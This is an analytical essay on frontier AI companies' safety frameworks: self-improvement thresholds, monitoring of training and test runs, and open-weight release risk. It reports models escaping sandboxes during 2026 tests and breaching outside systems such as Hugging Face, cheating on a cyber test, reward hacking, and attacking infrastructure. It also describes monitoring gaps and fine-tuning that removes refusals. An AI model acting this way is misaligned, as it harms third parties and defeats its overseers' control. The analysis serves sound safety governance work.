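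| Framework | Lower research threshold | Higher research threshold | What follows from the higher one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.1 (2025) | Automates an entry-level researcher | Dramatically accelerates effective scaling | Security against state-backed thieves at minimum; probably also a case that misalignment risks are under control |
| Anthropic, 3.4 (2026) | None | Could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles because of AI | Depends largely on what competitors are doing |
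| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Equals a mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generational improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (2026) | Has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Automates any capabilities team at similar cost | Very strong security, if the whole field adopts it; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

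### Why double means 81 times

Anthropic explains its doubling rule with an example. Suppose in a normal year a company trains with three times as much computing power as the year before, and its methods also become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Since growth compounds, effective compute would then grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, rather than 18-fold.

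Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less, because better research mainly improves methods, while the supply of chips depends on money, factories and electricity. Suppose, generously, that researchers who are twice as productive make two years of efficiency gains in one. Efficiency then grows ninefold while computing power still grows threefold, so the total increase is 27-fold, or one and a half normal years of progress.

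To reach 81 times with the same supply of chips, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold in one year, a gain that would normally take three. Even this assumes that doubling research effort doubles progress, and Anthropic warns that it may not. For instance, experiments also need computing power, so faster researchers may spend longer waiting for results.

The numbers are only an illustration, but they show how faster progress would affect a testing schedule. Effective compute quadruples in about seven and a half months if it grows ninefold a year, and in less than four months if it grows 81-fold. Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months apart, and at the doubled rate a normal year of progress would happen in that time.

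OpenAI's Critical level is far higher. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, so a year at five times the normal rate would multiply it by 9⁵, or about 59,000. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures progress in generations of models, and progress in 2024 may have been faster or slower than in Anthropic's hypothetical year.

The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this trigger comes too late. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before OpenAI had to stop. That figure is right if "several months" means about seven, but if it means three, the total would be 15 months' worth. OpenAI doesn't specify the number of months, and the critique adds that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement.

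The critique somewhat underrates OpenAI's other sign, a superhuman research agent, which could appear before any acceleration. But OpenAI sets no specific test for such an agent, so the company would have to judge for itself whether one had appeared. According to the critique, self-improvement was also the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators.

As a replacement, the critique proposes a limit based on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task would take a person if a model can complete it half the time. OpenAI would stop when the horizon passed two months, and an independent body would decide when that had happened. This limit would be easier to apply than a rule about generations, although someone would first have to build a good set of tasks that each take a person months.

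OpenAI may change its definition anyway when it rewrites the framework.

### When AI makes up for a slowdown

The hardest question for Anthropic was what to compare the current rate of progress with. Version 3.1, from April 2026, used the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Version 3.4, from July, added a second comparison, the fastest rate Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Progress now has to be double both rates to meet the threshold.

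Suppose a company's effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, but chips become scarce and it would grow only threefold without help from AI. That is half the normal rate, because two years of threefold growth multiply to ninefold. AI then doubles the rate, which restores the usual ninefold growth. This would count as a doubling under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4, because growth is no faster than before.

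Anthropic made the change so that the threshold would mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better models speed up the work on still better ones. It argues that if AI merely offsets a slowdown, progress may well continue at the same rate.

This seems right about speed, since testers have as much time as before if models improve no faster. But in this example the company already depends on AI for half its progress, so a misaligned model would have many opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage may cover that problem. Progress could also speed up suddenly if chips became plentiful again, which is a reason to track the size of AI's contribution even while the total rate looks normal.

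### What Anthropic would have to do

Crossing Anthropic's current threshold would not automatically stop development. The company recommends that every developer at this level have security against the strongest plausible attackers, controls that even the developer's own chief executive could not get around, and strong evidence that its models lack dangerous goals. Anthropic plans to work on many of these measures itself, including by logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for problems, but it doesn't promise to achieve them before continuing development.

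Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

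A close race with one careless competitor fits neither situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it isn't obliged to pause. Otherwise, the main requirement is that outsiders review any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers the model. OpenAI's framework is triggered much later but requires a stricter response.

### How fast things were moving in 2026

Anthropic said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work.

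Despite its sharp rise, the share of work Claude leads is weak evidence of how fast research is progressing. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude mostly leads work that wasn't delaying the rest. Leading 26% of the work under supervision is also far from replacing the whole research staff.

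OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The claim doesn't settle whether OpenAI has reached its High level, which requires a system to help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a good mid-career engineer would. An intern is less senior than that engineer, but a researcher who can run a dozen copies of the system around the clock may get more done than one with a single engineer.

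Also in September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the rate of progress. METR looked at the same question from inside the company between 12 August and 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark results, it calculated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it. Researchers still used the models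 mainly as assistants.

A rough doubling seems to reach the threshold, but METR measured something slightly different. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and the current rate is about 1.7 times the rate without AI. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025, which overlaps with its baseline, may have been unusually slow. If so, the increase over Anthropic's fastest earlier period would also be smaller.

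On the other hand, the upper end of METR's range is well above 2, and Anthropic's rule also applies if the company *expects* a doubling. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR thought that the rate of development could by default accelerate further. So by November 2026 it was no longer obvious that Anthropic was below its threshold. McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks on where the company stood.

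In informal polls on Slack, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, as Diario Popular also reports. These estimates may be too high, but the difference between 12 and about 2 supports Anthropic's point that individual productivity is a poor measure of overall progress.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgment more than usual. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a fair concern, but withholding the details leaves the public unable to judge how close Anthropic is to one of its most important thresholds.

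### Correction or retreat?

Anthropic has worded its threshold for automated AI research in five different ways in less than two years. A company might do this because the concept is new and hard to measure, or because it keeps getting closer to the threshold and doesn't want to cross it.

Anthropic's change in April 2026 looks like an honest correction. Version 3.0 had described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress or twice the productivity, and Anthropic specified progress. If it had chosen productivity and accepted its employees' estimates, it would probably have crossed the threshold already.

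The July change is also reasonably defensible. Version 3.0 compared progress with a historical period, so it would not have counted AI that only offset a slowdown either. Version 3.4 partly restores that comparison. Anthropic explains why and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

But the July change made the threshold harder to cross in two ways. Anthropic added the second comparison, and it replaced the condition that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" with one that it "seems likely to" do so. METR's finding would probably meet the older condition but may not meet the newer one. McCandlish says Anthropic arranged METR's review earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. So Anthropic may well have raised the threshold when it expected to get closer to it.

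Anthropic's removal of the entry-level threshold in February 2026 is harder to defend. Two weeks earlier, the company had admitted that this level was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were too subjective. Yet it is surely easier to test whether a model can do a junior researcher's job than to estimate how fast a whole company would have progressed without AI. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

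Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is now higher, and crossing it has weaker consequences. Anthropic no longer has to show that misalignment risks are at an acceptable level once a model crosses the threshold. Sabotage reports and Risk Reports partly make up for this, since they address many of the same dangers whether or not a model has crossed the threshold.

### Thresholds for ability instead of speed

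OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a different kind of threshold. The industry would share a set of limits based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other tests. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

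A rule like this avoids the hardest part of Anthropic's definition, which is estimating how fast progress would have been without AI. The limit applies to a model whether people or AI did the research behind it. If progress accelerated, the company would reach the next limit sooner and have to stop there until it was ready.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), citing TechCrunch. OpenAI published its values over time to help establish a common measure, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

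## Training and testing runs with access to tools

Limits of this kind would apply to a model still in training. The early frameworks treated training mainly as a time when someone might steal the model, and testing as a way to check whether a release would be safe. In 2026, models from several companies broke into other organisations' systems during their developers' tests.

### How a run can reach outsiders

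At their simplest, training means teaching a model to predict text and testing means marking its answers to questions. Nothing happens outside the company's own computers, so the runs themselves pose little risk to outsiders.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so it has to run programs to learn programming and look things up to learn research. Developers give the model the tools it needs and confine it to a sandbox. If the sandbox has a security flaw, the model can act on real systems much as a customer's agent can.

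The number of attempts matters too. A model that tried to leave its sandbox once in every 100,000 attempts would do so about ten times in a run of a million. Training can also make such behavior more common through "reward hacking", in which a model earns a higher reward by completing a task in a way its developer didn't intend.

Safety tests add their own danger. OpenAI wants its tests to match what a determined attacker could do, so its Preparedness Framework calls for running a model in something close to its most dangerous form, with few refusals and the best available scaffolds. The framework also commits OpenAI to bringing in outside testers for some models, but that passage sets no security requirements for the testers' computers.

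### The incidents of 2026

The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated testing environment and got into Hugging Face's servers. The models were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. According to Transformer, they were cheating on a test of their cybersecurity skills, and Hugging Face held the answers.

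Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu, reports that an independent testing company working with Meta had misconfigured the test.

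On 20 September, another OpenAI model got limited access to the internet, this time during training. It reached a public chatbot service, according to InfoCom. The known consequences were much milder than in July, but OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

There were many more cases than these. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint says the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also says about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted around two and a half days, and that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites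 in June. No court has ruled on these claims.

### What the frameworks asked for at this stage

The frameworks contained little that would have prevented these incidents. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. At that level, version 2 of its Preparedness Framework required security controls during development and protection against misaligned behavior in large-scale internal deployments. A test probably does not count as an internal deployment, since nobody is using the model for real work.

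OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap because it did not cover every training run or test that used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered riskiest.

In its September announcement about Astra, OpenAI said that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The company based this on its own tests, which it ran after the incident, when it knew what the attack looked like. If the finding is right, OpenAI already had adequate protection but wasn't using it where the incident happened. That is partly excusable, because a safeguard that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability. But a monitor that alerts staff when a model attacks the wrong target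 would not interfere with the test.

Other companies' rules also depended mostly on a model's capabilities. METR's comparison of the published policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says their conditions for halting development apply when worrying capabilities emerge before the protections are ready. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's rule that its governance bodies approve a response plan once a model reaches an "alert threshold". A model that reached no new threshold but ran in a badly configured sandbox would trigger neither kind of rule.

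Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, came closest to covering these runs. For ASL-3 models, it required the company to log training runs and monitor the logs for unexpected attempts to act in the real world. The events of 2026 fit that description fairly well.

### How OpenAI applied the Critical clause to Astra

OpenAI's framework had one strong rule for models in development. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI first applied this rule to Astra, a model it says had no part in the Hugging Face incident.

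| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment; kept its largest planned run and many Astra workloads on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run, but held back some smaller experimental ones |
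| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI paused the parts of Astra's development that fell short of its new requirements and let other parts continue, which on a literal reading is not what the clause requires. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, but the framework uses the word "halt".

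OpenAI has two decent replies. First, the clause stops applying once the company has specified a standard, and OpenAI was writing new security requirements throughout August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) already lists isolated testing environments, restricted network access, better protection of model weights, and monitoring of all agentic uses of Astra, including in training and evaluation. Second, Astra was only possibly Critical until 1 September, and the duty to halt appears only beside the threshold itself, although the duty to have extra safeguards also covers models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach that level.

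But if the clause applied only once OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, as the second reply holds, it never stopped anything, because by then OpenAI had restarted the largest run and decided that the model was safe enough to release. It seems more reasonable to apply the clause from 7 August, and to say that OpenAI followed the clause's purpose fairly well and its wording loosely.

The lack of a published standard is a bigger problem. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it didn't. It described many of Astra's safeguards in detail, but outsiders can't tell whether they were sufficient under the framework, which sets no standard for safeguards at this level. In effect, OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged that it had met them, all within 25 days and with a flagship product waiting.

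OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model very hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when it ran without the public product's safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that staff could not use Astra or similar models until the models had passed an alignment evaluation. But a company can train a model on the lessons it drew from the last incident, so a good result on a test based on that incident is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in the next one.

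It is also hard to say how much of the slowdown the framework caused. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could access the internet, although no clause required it to. When it announced the later measures, the company told reporters they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But in its own post, OpenAI names the incident and the evidence about Astra as the two developments behind its changes. Both probably mattered, and the framework alone would probably have produced a slower and narrower response.

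### A rewrite in instalments

In a post on 18 August, OpenAI promised to change its Preparedness Framework. News reports described this as a rewrite, whereas OpenAI wrote that it will "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It also called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which suggests more than minor changes.

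OpenAI's post already contained the most important change, which was to require its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was at the High level, so a safeguard that OpenAI had previously applied only to some runs became mandatory well below the Critical level. After 7 August, OpenAI extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools.

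Under these rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. Up to an hour could pass before anyone stopped a run, which is slow for a fast-moving attack but far better than two and a half days. According to IT之家, OpenAI has since built a system, Control Room, that can stop a research workload within 35 seconds of receiving the order. This shortens only the last step, since a person or an automated system must still give the order.

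At the end of September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

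OpenAI's proposal relies on alignment training, containment and monitoring. To base a safety case on them, a developer would have to argue that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm, that it probably couldn't escape if it tried, and that people would notice and stop it if it did. Each claim compensates for weaknesses in the others, although a more capable model could undermine all three at once.

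A safety case is harder to make for a model in training than for a finished product, because the model keeps changing and evidence about last week's checkpoint may not apply to this week's. A useful safety case would therefore need to specify in advance which results would stop the run. OpenAI partly addresses this by recommending that developers track whether models recognise tests and set "blocking thresholds" for this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also recommends tamper-proof records of agents' actions, so that investigators can trust the records later.

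OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it may not be able to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposed guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so taken literally they would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an evaluation. Better containment and monitoring would help in evaluations too.

The third instalment was the scheme of 18 November, which puts safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI said it now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted that month will check some of the same claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims Apollo Research will assess. The first is that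 training did not reward models for subverting their developers, which is one of the premises a safety case for training would need.

As of early December 2026, more than three months after the announcement, OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework, and version 2, from April 2025, still seems to be current. OpenAI's practice now clearly includes requirements that version lacks, but they are spread over several posts, which the company can revise or drop more quietly than a numbered framework with a change log. In May, OpenAI described the framework as the place where it defines its own approach to the most serious risks, including where this goes beyond the law, but that is no longer true for risks during training.

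OpenAI was dealing with further incidents and still learning what works, which may explain the delay. Staffing may also have contributed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

For the other companies, there is more evidence of changes in practice than of changes to their written frameworks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks but said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July, the same month the company disclosed the three breaches. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, which contains the exemption for further development, dates from April. It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta has amended its framework because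 of the incidents.

### A security problem or a kind of deployment?

One could argue that none of this needs a new concept in a safety framework. In several of the cases, somebody had configured a test badly or left a gap in its isolation, and a new definition of deployment wouldn't have closed any of the gaps. Companies know how to deal with such mistakes by separating networks, limiting permissions and checking contractors' work, and OpenAI did much of this within weeks.

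This argument is strongest for the Meta case, where the problem seems to have been one contractor's error. It is weaker for OpenAI. By 18 August the company had spent weeks hardening its research environment, but a month later a model in training got past its restrictions. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. If that is correct, the company also needs evidence about how the model is likely to behave, which a security team can't supply by fixing networks.

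A framework can also specify who may stop a run, on what evidence, and what must happen before it resumes. These questions are hard to answer well during an incident, when a pause is expensive. OpenAI says that its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

The opposite view is that training with tools is a form of deployment. Rules about deployment exist mainly to protect outsiders, and unreleased models harmed Hugging Face. Bonta's office makes a similar argument without using the word "deployment". According to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major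 AI lab has identified.

However, treating every run as a deployment would create other problems. Frameworks require developers to test a model before deploying it, so if the test counted as a deployment, they would need test results before they could run the test. Many deployment safeguards would also be useless in these runs. A training run has no customers to vet or ban, and refusals make it harder to measure what a model can do.

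It is probably better to treat these runs as a separate stage with its own requirements, as OpenAI's November scheme does. The requirements should depend on how capable the model is and what it could reach if its sandbox failed. A weak model that runs code on an isolated machine needs little oversight, but a model with High cyber capability needs a lot, even if the test lasts only an afternoon. OpenAI's August monitoring rule already works roughly this way, since it applies to any model at Sol's level or above that is trained or tested with tools. OpenAI could add the rule to the Preparedness Framework in a sentence or two.

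Such a rule should also apply when outside testers run the model. In August, OpenAI promised to give its outside testing partners recommended security controls for risky evaluations. A recommendation is weaker than a condition of access, and Meta's experience suggests that a developer should make sure the tester's environment is secure before sharing the model.

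## Open-weight releases

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, keep and change the model, and the developer loses most of its safeguards. A developer that lends a model to an outside tester, by contrast, can set conditions and end the arrangement.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or ban users, recall copies or make anyone install a fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes these losses in detail. It is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights.

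One expert team can train away a model's refusals and publish the altered model, so most users don't need the skill to do it themselves. Fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its refusals.

Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power that the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced groups. This offers some protection, but it is getting weaker. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, a model with 816 billion parameters that Meta released in October 2026 can run on two Apple desktop computers. Fine-tuning such a model takes more computing power, but people who lack it can still run a copy that someone else has altered.

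Open weights also have large benefits. Outside researchers can study how a model works and check the developer's claims about it. Organisations with sensitive data can run it on their own premises, and security teams can adapt it to find flaws in their own software. For a weak model, these benefits easily outweigh the risks.

For a strong open-weight model, the developer has to consider what it could do after other people have altered it. Many earlier open-weight releases came with figures on how often the model refused unsafe requests, but those figures are of little use for judging a version that somebody has trained not to refuse.

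### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Its Preparedness Framework lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment. In its default form, the larger model was below the High level in all three tracked categories. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also addresses whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

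In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI staff trained the larger model as an attacker might. They trained it to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in hacking, using practice challenges. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from the High level in that area.

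OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. It used its own best training methods, which are probably better than most attackers', and didn't release the altered models.

The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High too.

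In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out, but lower on OpenAI's three other tests. It scored above the human expert baseline of about 20% on long written questions about biological threats, but was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training on that skill. On four further tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

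The hacking training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model failed every task without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network would probably get caught.

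OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after this training. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

### Was the test hard enough?

Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which OpenAI required to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table shows eight. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations, for instance by correcting a biology test that had overstated models' performance.

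METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, so whether it counted as High depended largely on the fourth, a test of laboratory protocols. METR asked which expert scores a model would have to beat to count as High. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process", and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which it did not share. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High.

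This is more troubling in light of OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent less than three weeks earlier. OpenAI had treated the agent as High in biology partly because earlier OpenAI models had come close to the threshold, but it now used one of those models, o3, as evidence that gpt-oss was safe to release. OpenAI could fairly answer that the agent was better than o3 at some research tasks and that gpt-oss, on the whole, was not. Still, a developer has more reason for precaution with a model it can't withdraw once it is released.

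Real attackers might also get more out of the model than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try to restore the knowledge OpenAI had filtered out. METR adds that the exercise excluded actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result. OpenAI did try several extra methods in cybersecurity, but none added more than four percentage points.

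A harder problem is that the result reflects only the methods available in 2025. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a better harness can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. If someone invents a better harness for a hosted model, the developer can retest the model and tighten its safeguards. OpenAI could retest gpt-oss to learn how dangerous it had become, but could not tighten the safeguards on copies it had already released.

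METR's review was not fully independent either, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between a draft of the study and the published version, though it says its conclusions did not change.

### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI's second question reflects a common argument for publishing weights. The argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists:

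1. Models with similar dangerous abilities are already open.
2. The new model adds little to what they can do.
3. So its release adds little risk.

The first premise is fairly easy to check, and once true it stays true, because nobody can recall the older models. It was mostly true of gpt-oss. But the comparison has to be with models that attackers can use. In biology, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests and wasn't available to the public. It used this version to estimate what someone might achieve by getting around o3's refusals, but getting around refusals is harder than downloading a model that doesn't refuse.

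The second premise depends on good measurement. Some of OpenAI's results have margins of error of several percentage points, so a small improvement could go unnoticed. On a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models even before the extra training. However, OpenAI did not fine-tune its competitors' models, which probably made its own look more dangerous by comparison.

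Test scores also don't measure all the effects of a release. A model that is no more capable than its predecessors but runs on a laptop could give many more people the same ability.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless a small gain in ability brings only a small gain in risk. That assumption can fail when a model solves the one step that was holding attackers back. It can also seem to hold for each release but fail across a series of them.

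Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could each add little risk but together add a serious amount, and they recommend looking at absolute risk as well as marginal risk. For example, suppose open models score 40 on a test of dangerous ability, serious danger begins at 60, and each new release scores 4 points higher than the last. The fifth release would reach 60, but all five developers could truthfully claim that their own model added only 4 points, because each release raised the baseline for the next.

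A single developer's restraint may well achieve little if the other four go ahead, which explains why even a careful company might release its model. But this is a better argument for a shared limit than for no limit. Restraint can also give defenders a few months to fix vulnerable software.

Another solution is to keep the baseline fixed, which Meta did with a small change of wording. Its framework covers only catastrophic outcomes that are "net new". In Meta (2025), the first version, this meant outcomes that nobody could achieve "with existing tools and resources". Read literally, those tools included other companies' open models, so every release by a competitor could shrink the list of dangers Meta had to consider. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds "but without access to general-purpose AI", which excludes competitors' models from the baseline.

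Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative effect of releases, but they also recommend lighter checks for models that are much less capable than the best closed models. The second recommendation has a similar weakness, since the same model would need less checking a year later merely because closed models had improved.

*TamperBench* (2026) puts open models only several months behind closed ones, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the gap at about four months in 2026. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. If the gap in hacking is also four months, an open model of similar ability would appear around January 2027. The gap may be wider in hacking than in general ability, but developers probably don't have long to agree on a limit.

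### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Developers could release stronger models safely if the models' safeguards survived fine-tuning, a property researchers call tamper resistance. Current methods mostly lack it. Tse and colleagues cite work showing that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo both refusals and attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. In one case, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples was enough. These forgetting methods seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

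Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to work better than patching a model afterwards. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning much more strongly than patched models and do just as well on unrelated tasks.

The results for gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity content and roughly halved several kinds of biology data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. Perhaps the filtering was too mild, or the model learned enough from what remained.

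Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that it finds online or that a user supplies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that a model ignorant of a field might be worse at searching for answers, as a layperson would be, but notes that there is no known direct test of this in large models. It also describes tamper-resistant protection against the use of search tools to find dangerous information as an unsolved problem.

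Researchers have lacked a common way to measure progress because different studies used different attacks and measures of success. TamperBench addresses this by testing 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses, against the same nine attacks.

A newer approach is meant to stop a released model from later learning a particular skill. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) contrasts this with earlier defenses, which are mainly designed to preserve refusals and general safety training. Other researchers have tried to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model that the developer could leave out of the release, but so far only at small scale.

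*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, calls built-in safeguards of this kind promising but "early-stage and technically demanding". For now, a developer should assume that someone will get an open-weight model to do anything it is capable of.

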